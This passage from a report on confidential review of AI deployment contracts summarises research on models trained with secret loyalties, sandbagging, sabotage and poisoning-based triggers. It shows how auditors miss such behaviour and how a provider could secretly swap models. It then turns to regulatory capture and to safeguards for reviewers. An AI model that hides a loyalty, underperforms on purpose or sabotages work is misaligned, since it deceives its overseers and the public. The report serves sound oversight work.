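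Five standard techniques, including direct questions, never detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew which circumstances triggered the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the detection rate reached 17% for one technique on one model, but most results stayed between zero and 10%. Each combination was tested with only 30 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The loyalty also did not always show in unfamiliar conversations, which may have made it harder to find.

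The reviewer of a ministry's contract has an advantage over these auditors, because the ministry is the obvious beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger also suggest a way to test such a suspicion. They repeated one audit with the names of four other politicians in place of the favoured one, and the model gave loyal-looking answers in 18% of cases for the favoured politician and 4% to 8% for the others. A reviewer could similarly send each request twice, once about the ministry and once about a different ministry, and compare the answers. The comparison is essential because ordinary models also gave loyal-looking answers when the prompts pushed them hard enough.

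Checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the planted examples with ordinary conversations, took 100 at random and asked another AI model to rate how worrying each one was. When one example in eight was planted, five of the seven that got the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three that got the highest rating was. A reviewer with the developer's training data for the ministry's version could do the same and read the few examples with the highest ratings.

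But random samples of training data have the same weakness as random requests. IAPS cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of several sizes. If those 250 were among a million documents, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 2.5% of the time. The reviewer would need software that scans all the data and a way to know that the developer had handed over all of it.

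### False accusations and realistic requests

An auditor can also accuse an innocent developer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could tell which of five models were "sandbagging", or hiding their abilities. A rival team prepared the models and gave odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to some that were not sandbagging. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internals, but they classified only one model correctly. They flagged all three models that were not sandbagging and missed one of the two that were.

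The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration made the sandbagging models show their full ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The auditors finished with two of five correct. Taylor and colleagues tested only one team of auditors and a few models, so their results don't give a general error rate, but they are a reason not to treat a suspicious answer as proof of a side letter.

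A model can favour someone without any agreement to do so. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. A reviewer who finds favouritism therefore has to compare the finding with the contract and the training records.

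Auditors did much better in an experiment described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its internal work while mostly behaving normally elsewhere, much as a customised model might behave differently for one ministry. Two other models were not saboteurs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the clues to the other two were in individual conversations and were lost when the agent summarised thousands of them.

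This was an easier test, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The auditor also knew that the target was Anthropic, and the agent could produce realistic examples of the company's work. Treutlein and colleagues concluded from their measurements that such models should be hard to tell from innocent ones without material from the relevant setting. For the ministry's version, that material is the requests its officials send, which the ministry may not want to share.

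### Retraining a copy to expose a behaviour

A newer method, described in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), may suit customised models. It retrains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the model's adjustable parameters change, often between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form picks it up more readily than one that doesn't.

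Researchers tried this on Qwen3.6, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. Changing 5% of the adjustable parameters produced this behaviour at 64% of the level produced by changing all of them. For two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

The auditor needs to know roughly what the behaviour is, but not what triggers it. In tests on seven of the *AuditBench* models, examples on a related topic were enough. To look for Term C, a reviewer could write a few hundred answers that openly favour the ministry, retrain copies of the ministry's version and the standard version on them, and see whether the ministry's version learns faster. The standard version would serve as a control, though other training for the ministry might also affect the result. Kane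 and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and the seven models did not include the one with a preference for Russia.

The table compares results by the access auditors had.

| Experiment | Querying only | Weights, internals or retraining | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 blind audit | One team, which failed | Three teams, which all succeeded | The same three teams |
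| Bricken and colleagues | No separate result | 13% of attempts, or 42% when pooled | Used in the same attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% with chat, up to 58.0% with the best tool | Better than chat on some models, worse on others | Not tested |
| Lamerton and Roger | 0% without the politician's name, up to 17% with it | Not tested | Planted examples stood out in samples |
| Taylor and colleagues | No separate result | 1 of 5 models correct, then 2 of 5 with retraining | Not tested |
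| Treutlein and colleagues | 5 of 5 models correct, with a human auditor | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kane and colleagues | Ten techniques could not tell models with a hidden behaviour from models without it | Retraining separated the two groups | Not tested |

The case for giving reviewers the training data is stronger than for giving them the weights alone. But all of these models are artificial, except for a few that Kane and colleagues tested. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) warns that tests on models with narrow, deliberately planted behaviours seem to make interpretability methods look better than they are. Term C would also be planted deliberately, so the experiments may be a better guide to hidden contract terms than to the accidental faults that most of the researchers worry about.

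### Is the tested model the one in use?

The developer could send the reviewer a version without Term C and the ministry a version with it. Even without deceit, the reviewer could test the wrong model if the developer has since updated the ministry's copy.

Researchers have studied a commercial version of this problem, in which a company charges for one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that tests of a model's answers often miss subtle substitutions, and that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers providers that send only some requests to a substitute. An auditor with the advertised model's weights can check how probable the answers are under that model, but substitution is still hard to detect when it affects only a small share of requests.

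The formula for refusals shows why. Suppose a service is presented as running the standard model, which refuses 30% of weapons questions, but sends one request in ten to the ministry's version, which refuses 10%. It then refuses 28% overall. Detecting the difference takes about 8,100 requests to each service, compared with 59 when every request goes to the ministry's version.

*CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests can also wrongly suggest that an honest provider has switched models when it has only made an authorised change to the system prompt, the settings for generating answers or the numerical format of the weights. It proposes that the provider list every authorised configuration in its claim, and that the auditor test whether any of them explains the answers. The ministry's contract could include this list as an annex.

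*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) describes how an auditor who knows the advertised model and the provider's motive for changing it can test statistically for undisclosed retraining while limiting the rate of false alarms. In the ministry's case the reviewer knows both, but the test can at best show that someone changed the model, and the contract permits some changes.

Hashing offers more direct proof. A model's weights are a file, so the reviewer can hash the tested copy and compare the result with the hash of the copy on the ministry's server. Somebody still has to confirm that the server runs this file. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers trusted execution environments the strongest solution. These are protected areas of a computer's hardware that hash the software and weights they load and produce a signed report. They guard against someone using software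 to substitute another model, but outsiders must be able to inspect the code they run, and there must be a reliable way to distribute the correct hashes. The ministry and the developer would also have to install the hardware. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that other methods also depend on trusted equipment or a cooperative provider.

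The reviewer needs separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the filters and their settings, because checking the weights alone could miss a term. If a line in the system prompt implements Term B, or Term A depends on removing a filter, the weights may be identical to the standard model's.

An outsider cannot send test requests to a model on a classified network, and the ministry's staff may control the servers. A reviewer could instead test a copy of the model elsewhere and give hashes of its files to an inspector with a security clearance. The inspector would hash the files on the server and report only whether the hashes match, which would reveal nothing about the ministry's missions. But the reviewer would have to trust the hashing software and an inspector whom the government had cleared.

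A match would also not make up for unrealistic tests. If classified documents trigger Term C, a reviewer who tests the copy with public ones may never see its effect. A reviewer with security clearance could test the model inside the network with a sample of real requests and look for answers that favour the ministry.

All of these checks can go out of date within a day. If the ministry edits the prompt in February, an inspection in January will not have covered the new version. To catch such changes, the server would have to record a hash of each model, prompt or filter in a tamper-proof log whenever it loads one, and the inspector would have to compare every entry with the list of configurations the contract allows.

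## How do reviewers come to serve the parties they review?

Suppose the reviewer's tests expose Term C, the model's secret preference for the invented ministry. The public benefits from the discovery only if the reviewer objects. A captured reviewer can approve the contract without saying anything more, because the confidentiality rules already require silence.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process in which an industry intentionally and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They focus mainly on companies but accept that other interest groups can do the same, which would include a ministry that wants its contract approved. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, likewise call something capture only if industry influence led to a policy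 outcome that harms the public interest.

A bad decision is therefore not enough to show capture. A reviewer might approve Term A, the lower refusal rate on weapons analysis, through incompetence if nobody in the office can tell a harmless answer from a dangerous one. If three people have to read forty contracts and miss the problem, the office lacks resources, which is capture only if the developers lobbied to keep its budget small. It is also not capture if the reviewer reads the new answers, concludes that they help arms-control inspectors, and approves the term on its merits, even though the ministry gets what it wanted.

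Some writers use "capture" more narrowly. *Regulatory Capture*, a law article, classes bribes, promises of a later job and threats to deny reappointment as corruption rather than capture. The wider meaning is more useful for judging confidential review, because a reviewer who hides Term C in return for a job does the public the same harm as one who has come to share the ministry's view of it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests have made regulation worse but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. A reviewer who strikes bad terms from most contracts but lets one powerful ministry keep them is weakly captured. One who approves everything is strongly captured, because the public would probably be better off with no review.

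### Why a small group can win

The modern theory dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler listed four ways an industry may want to use the state's power to force people to do things, which no company has: to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitute products, and fix prices. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry up to 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

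Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 per person. That was too little to make most people study oil policy, while the refiners had a great deal at stake. ProMarket (2021) explains that a compact group of producers can organise, lobby, fund campaigns and reward politicians with later jobs more easily than scattered consumers can.

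Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in "The Theory of Economic Regulation," as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. According to a later critique in ProMarket, he overclaimed when he wrote that regulation is, as a rule, for the industry's benefit. He did allow for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

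A deployment deal is an extreme case of the imbalance Stigler described in 1971. The developer and the ministry each know exactly what they want from the reviewer. Everybody else may lose a little from a model that quietly favours the ministry, but they do not know that the contract term behind it exists, whereas consumers in 1971 could at least have looked up the oil quotas.

Groups other than developers and their customers might also put pressure on a reviewer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the economic interests of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. A professional association could push a reviewer to reject harmless deals that might take work from its members. The paper also stresses that capture can happen without corruption.

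### The reviewer in the middle

Stigler explains who has a motive to influence the state, but does not separate the officials who see the evidence from the politicians they work for. Jean Tirole made this distinction in a 1986 article on collusion in organisations. In his model, a principal wants a good result, an agent does the work, and a supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the agent. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot forge it. If the evidence is bad for the agent, the agent gains by paying the supervisor to hide it, so the principal has to make reporting it more attractive to the supervisor than hiding it.

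In a confidential deal, the public is the principal, the reviewer is the supervisor, and the developer is the agent. The ministry may also be an agent, either alongside the developer or instead of it.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulated companies in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). Congress wants to pay a company no more than necessary, but only the company and sometimes the regulator know how low its costs are. If the regulator hides evidence of low costs, the company can collect a price meant for a less efficient one. Laffont and Tirole found that the best response is to reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation. One way is to let companies keep less of what they save by cutting costs, but this weakens their incentive to be efficient even when nobody has been captured.

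They also concluded that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, which in their model means that Congress knows less than the industry. The regulator can offer to hide evidence, which is of no use to a group that would gain from disclosure. A summary of an earlier version, *The politics of government decision-making*, contrasts this with theories in which regulation goes to the highest bidder. On this reasoning, even a wealthy campaign group that wants the ministry's contract exposed might have less influence over the reviewer than the developer.

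### An illustration with numbers

The model below is much simpler than Laffont and Tirole's and uses invented figures. The reviewer is an auditing firm that has found Term C and must decide whether to report it.

- G is what the firm's silence is worth to the developer, for instance because the ministry would cancel the contract after an objection.
- k is what a dollar of favours is worth to the firm. It is less than 1 because cash would be an obvious crime, and less direct favours, such as a promise of future work, are worth less to the firm than they cost the developer.
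- w is what the firm gains by being honest, for example in fees and reputation.
- q is the probability that somebody exposes its silence.
- L is what exposure would cost it.

The developer will spend at most G on favours, so silence brings the firm at most kG, minus an expected loss of qL. Honesty brings it w. The firm therefore stays honest if

w + qL ≥ kG

With G = $50 million, k = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = $20 million, the favours are worth up to $10 million to the firm and the expected loss is $2 million. The reviewer must then gain at least $8 million from being honest. The table shows how this figure changes.

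| Change to the starting figures | kG | qL | Smallest w that keeps the firm honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Exposure is likelier (q = 0.5) | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Exposure is very unlikely (q = 0.01) | $10 million | $0.2 million | $9.8 million |
| Silence is worth less (G = $10 million) | $2 million | $2 million | $0 |
| Nobody offers favours | $0 | $2 million | −$2 million |

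Secrecy lowers q, the chance that a silence comes to light, because fewer people can compare the firm's verdict with the contract. If the deal were public and q were one half, fear of exposure alone would keep this firm honest. Under a confidentiality rule that cut q to one in ten, the firm would need $8 million to stay honest. If the deal were classified so thoroughly that q fell to one in a hundred, it would need only $1.8 million more, because the risk of exposure was already small.

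A government that is the counterparty can also lower w without offering the firm any favours. In the last row of the table, w is negative, which means that the firm fears exposure enough to report Term C even if honesty cost it up to $2 million. But suppose an honest report earns the firm $1 million in reputation and loses it government work worth $4 million. Then w is −$3 million, and the firm stays silent. When q is only 0.01, a net loss of a little over $200,000 would be enough to keep it silent. The ministry would not have to make a threat if the firm knew that the ministry decided whether to renew its contract.

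The model leaves out a lot. Some reviewers would refuse any favour, which amounts to k = 0, and others never notice when the developer's interests conflict with the public's. The model also treats the decision as a single choice, although a real reviewer may handle the same developer's contracts for years. The model can show which conditions make silence tempting, but not how often reviewers give in.

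### Future jobs and continued access

Wei and colleagues looked for evidence on AI in early 2024 by holding 17 interviews with policy experts from government, research and civil society. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The most common answers were:

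- setting the agenda (15 interviews)
- advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings (13)
- influence through academia (10)
- managing what officials know (9)
- the status of technical experts and executives (7)
- influence through the media (7)

The list may have prompted some of these answers, and the interviews were about AI policy in general, not the review of contracts. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy, although many worried about its influence. The study is better evidence of how industry could capture policy than of how much it has done so.

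Two of the interviewees did not consider the movement of staff between government and industry a major problem yet, but another expected companies to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules, because such people have useful contacts. One example the interviewees gave was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company.

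Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted signs of capture in 100 news articles for *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026). They found ten cases of prominent people moving between government and industry, with six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials owned a stake in a company while in office. But six of the ten cases came from 25 articles that the researchers had chosen because the articles dealt with capture, and only four came from the other 75. News coverage also favours prominent people. The researchers say their results do not show any effect on regulation.

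This route could be especially tempting for a reviewer with a security clearance, because someone who is cleared and understands language models well has few obvious employers apart from the government and the developers that supply it.

Private reviewers can depend on a developer for their present income too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares firms that evaluate AI models with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. One of its examples is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, where Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Simulations suggest that testing 20 variants raises the expected score of the best one by about 50 points. The example shows how a developer can benefit from an evaluator's private arrangements, but it doesn't show that Chatbot Arena changed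 a result to please Meta.

A reviewer who takes no money may still need the developer's cooperation. The US government's testing unit receives models under voluntary agreements, so a developer could be slower to offer its next model if the unit objected strongly to Term A. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that companies could stall official inquiries and leave the government without a full picture. There is no public evidence that a developer has withdrawn access to punish a government reviewer, though such a dispute might well stay confidential.

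### The developer's expertise and a shared outlook

Reviewers who understand less than the developer have to ask it for help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to large technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know them better and can produce more figures. The staffer also recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials, who mixed useful information about cybercrime with points that suited the company.

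A reviewer of Term A might ask the developer which of the model's new answers could help someone build a weapon. If the developer plays down the danger, the reviewer can approve the term in good faith and without any reward. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be capture only if the developer did it deliberately and more than once. Cutting off contact would hardly help, because the reviewer needs someone to explain how the model works. For this reason, Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

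Advice can also influence which questions a reviewer thinks to ask. Interviewees said that companies regularly tell officials that the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China. One said that politicians adopt executives' views partly to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But none suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as one scholar has described regulators doing in finance.

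Reviewers of military deals are more likely to share the ministry's outlook than the developer's. Many people with security clearances have worked for the armed forces or intelligence agencies. They may already believe, as the Pentagon argued in court about Claude, that a refusal during an operation could get people killed. A reviewer who believes this might approve Term A without any pressure, and might be right to. It becomes a problem when every reviewer believes it and nobody asks which refusals protect civilians.

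### Reviewers whom the counterparty appoints

Most research on capture is about companies capturing government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists three groups that could capture an AI auditing system: a particular government, the AI industry and the auditors themselves. A government has the simplest method, because it can choose and remove the people who review its deals.

Good evidence shows that governments use their power to remove reviewers, but there is less evidence of how this affects the reviewers who remain. The removal of the Democratic members of the US privacy oversight board in January 2025 showed that such posts are insecure, but not that anyone on the board or in a similar job has since changed a decision out of fear. A reviewer who did so would have a strong reason to give another explanation.

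Some reviewers are too close to the government for the word "capture" to fit. China's internet regulator orders some behaviour changes itself, so nobody needs to capture it. The US testing unit is part of the executive branch, so if it follows the White House's wishes about a government contract, it may just be obeying its superiors. As with capture, the public gets no independent opinion, but these reviewers were never independent in the first place.

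### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-documented case of reviewers missing a hidden change in behaviour. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

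The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, let Boeing employees carry out part of the certification on its behalf. These employees had divided loyalties because they acted for the regulator but Boeing paid them. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them on to the FAA. The concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

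Boeing also kept information from the FAA's own staff. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, congressional investigators found that Boeing withheld crucial facts about MCAS from its customers, pilots and the regulator. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had concealed an important change to MCAS from the FAA group that sets training requirements. As a result, pilots' manuals and training materials left out MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud.

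The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blames the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture". That diagnosis covers several different failures. FAA staff who did not know about the change to MCAS were deceived rather than captured. The Boeing employee who knew of a problem and did not report it to the FAA is closer to the supervisor in Tirole's model, although nobody has shown that the employee kept quiet for fear of losing a job. The best evidence of capture is a finding quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Even after the first crash, the FAA did not act on its worry that pilots might not diagnose the fault quickly, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response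 Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules.

Like Term C, MCAS acted only in unusual conditions and surprised people who thought they knew the product. Two new aircraft crashed within five months, which led to investigations, lawsuits and the release of internal documents. But a model that occasionally flatters a ministry causes no crash to investigate, so a reviewer who kept quiet about it would be much less likely to be exposed.

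### How strong is the evidence for capture?

Carpenter and Moss think that critics allege capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a company president against trying to abolish the new federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission.

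They are equally critical of arguments that infer a regulation's purpose from whoever benefits, a method that Stigler recommended. Almost any regulation makes some people richer, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. The winners may have brought the rule about, or they may owe their gains to coincidence, official mistakes or a policy that also serves the public. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

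1. Set out a view of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the special interest.
3. Show that the special interest intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

This is a very high standard. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that the standard's own proponents admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest, but find the evidence even there weaker than most people assume. The first step is particularly hard for AI. When Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals.

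The 737 MAX case fits the definition of regulatory capture fairly well. Hardly anyone disputes that the public wants safe aircraft, FAA managers reportedly overruled the agency's experts on safety, and the committee concluded that they did so because Boeing wanted them to. But capture of an agency requires a repeated pattern, and it is less certain that this happened often enough to qualify.

No AI reviewer comes as close. The US testing unit's reports stopped appearing, which arguably harmed the public, but the known instruction came from the administration. An accusation that industry has captured the unit would fail at the third step because no published evidence shows that a developer asked for the reports to stop.

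For the invented contract, an accuser could probably complete the first step for Term C, since few people would defend a model that secretly favours a ministry. For Term B, on the border dispute, the ministry could reply that avoiding the topic keeps the peace, and the accuser would have to win that argument first. The second step requires a comparison with, for example, the reviewer's decisions on similar contracts or a recommendation from its own specialists that it ignored. The third requires messages, job offers or testimony that connect the approval to the ministry or the developer.

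Confidentiality keeps most of this evidence from outsiders, so the public can infer very little about a secret reviewer's honesty from a lack of proof that the reviewer was captured. Presuming guilt would also be unfair, because an honest reviewer who approved Term A for good reasons may be unable to publish them to answer a false accusation.

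## Which safeguards keep reviewers independent, and what do they cost?

Outsiders can rarely prove afterwards that a reviewer was captured, so safeguards have to prevent capture through rules about who appoints reviewers, who pays them and who checks their work. A field experiment on factories in India is good evidence that such rules can make reviewers more honest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

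Since 1996, many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when factories no longer hire and pay their own auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

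Under the old system's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But hardly anybody checked their readings. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid only about 24,000 (some $480) on average for an audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

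The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and put the other 233, selected at random, under a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
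- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, which showed how much its auditors had misreported. In the table of results, the first two rows count readings of particulates, an air pollutant, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where an auditor might place an invented figure to avoid attention.

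| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people.

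The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). The fall was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened or carried out closures in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where the excess was less than half the limit. The estimated fall also depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

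The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what the plants spent on reducing pollution. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at $7,300 but call these figures far from definitive. They cannot separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it was not randomised separately. Two years may be too short to show whether auditors and colleges would eventually collude.

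### What carries over to AI deals?

A central fund could pay reviewers of AI contracts too, perhaps from a levy on all developers, so that no developer could reward a favourable report. But in Gujarat the researchers ran the fund, and the regulator wanted accurate readings. If the invented ministry's government ran the fund, a party to the contract would still be paying the reviewer. It would be safer for a legislature or a national audit office to run it.

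Random assignment works less well when there are few reviewers. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, so a plant could not easily befriend its future auditor. If only three firms have staff who hold security clearances and understand language models, a developer can befriend all three before the draw. If two have already worked for the developer, only one candidate is left.

Repeat checks are also weaker deterrents when deals are rare. If each report has a 20% chance of a second check, an auditor who falsifies fifteen reports has a 96% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁵), while a reviewer who hides one bad term in one contract has only a 20% chance. With forty contracts a year, rechecking them all would make sense if there are enough experts.

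The colleges could also compare numbers. A second team of reviewers could likewise compare its figure for the refusal rate in Term A with the first team's, but it couldn't check the decision to approve Term B this way. Two honest teams might both fail to find the secret preference for the ministry in Term C, so their agreement would be weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that might help with Term C, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and watches whether the inspector reports it. An oversight body could have a laboratory train a harmless hidden preference into a few test models and give them to reviewers alongside real ones. Reviewers who repeatedly missed the planted preference would be incompetent or dishonest, and either would be a reason to replace them. The laboratory must not be the developer under review, because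 the developer could tell a friendly reviewer which models were tests.

Reforming the reviewers does not help if the parties submit nothing to review. About three in ten plants filed no audit in any given year, under both the old system and the new, though some said the rules did not apply to them. Reviewers likewise cannot assess a side letter that a ministry leaves out. The plants' behaviour also suggests that honest reports have the most effect where somebody punishes the violations they reveal.

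### Several reviewers with different appointers

A government could also lower the risk that every reviewer is captured by having several read the same contract. The opposition in parliament might appoint one, the national audit office another and the courts a third. Suppose each has a 0.3 probability of being captured, independently of the others. The probability that all three are captured is then 0.3³, or 0.027. But if the ministry controls all three appointments, either all three are captured or none is, and the probability stays at 0.3.

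Every additional reader can also leak. If each leaks with probability 0.02, the chance of at least one leak among three is 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.06. These probabilities are invented, but they show how the gain shrinks as reviewers are added.

| Reviewers | All captured, if independent | All captured, if one party controls them | At least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.040 |
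| 3 | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.300 | 0.078 |

Going from two reviewers to three lowers the risk of capture by 0.063 and raises the risk of a leak by 0.019. Leaving fees aside, the third reviewer is worth having if letting a bad contract through does at least 30% as much harm as a leak. A fourth reviewer lowers the risk of capture by almost the same amount as it raises the risk of a leak, so it is worth having only if letting a bad contract through does about as much harm as a leak, or more. For a contract full of military secrets, two or three reviewers may be the sensible limit.

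The probability is as low as 0.027 only if a single honest reviewer can stop the contract or at least force a closer look, and if honest reviewers always notice the problem. If the majority decides, two captured reviewers are enough to let the contract through, and the probability that at least two are captured is 0.216. If an honest reviewer finds Term C only half the time, the probability that all three let it pass, because they are captured or miss it, is 0.65³, or about 0.27. Three reviewers would then be little safer than one reviewer who always found the term when honest.

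The three reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, even with different appointers. They may have trained in the same agencies and know the same people. If they need security clearances, the government may be able to remove all three at once by withdrawing the clearances. If capture comes from such a shared cause half the time, the probability that all three are captured rises to about 0.16. Different appointers help only if no single party can undo all their choices. Using three reviewers also triples the demand for scarce experts, and each reviewer may work less carefully in the belief that the other two will catch any mistake.

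### Tenure, later jobs, dissent and whistleblowing

A fixed term protects a reviewer from dismissal, and a ban on reappointment removes the temptation to please whoever makes that decision. A single term of six or seven years would also outlast most governments. But a lazy or incompetent reviewer would also serve the full term, and a good one has to leave just when they have learned the work. A reviewer who cannot be reappointed also has more reason to think about their next job.

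Bans on later employment address that problem but make recruitment harder. Suppose a specialist earns $200,000 a year as a reviewer and could earn $600,000 at a developer. A two-year ban could cost them $800,000 in pay. Few people would accept that without compensation, and those who would might not be the most skilled. The ban also has to cover more than the developer under review, because otherwise a reviewer can still hope for a job with the ministry or one of its other contractors.

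A reviewer with the right to publish dissent can tell the public when the ministry overrules an objection. The statement could be as short as "I objected to one term, and the ministry kept it." This reveals less than a public summary of the contract, and the threat of publication may be enough to make the ministry negotiate. But even a short statement can harm an innocent party, because readers may imagine something worse than Term B, and the ministry cannot correct them without revealing the term. Foreign governments that already know which contract is under review could also learn something from the statement's timing.

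Whistleblower protection covers cases where the reviewers themselves are at fault. A junior analyst who sees a superior delete a finding about Term C needs to be able to report it to someone with the clearance to read the evidence and the power to act on it. An inspector general or a parliamentary committee could have both. Investigating complaints takes time, some complaints will be wrong, and every additional recipient of secrets may leak them. Anonymity is hard to guarantee in an office of three people, so protection against retaliation matters more there.

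In the earlier model of capture, paying reviewers from a central fund makes honesty more rewarding, employment bans reduce the value of favours, and whistleblowing makes exposure more likely. Several recent schemes for private reviewers of AI developers include some of these safeguards.

### Evaluators inside the developers

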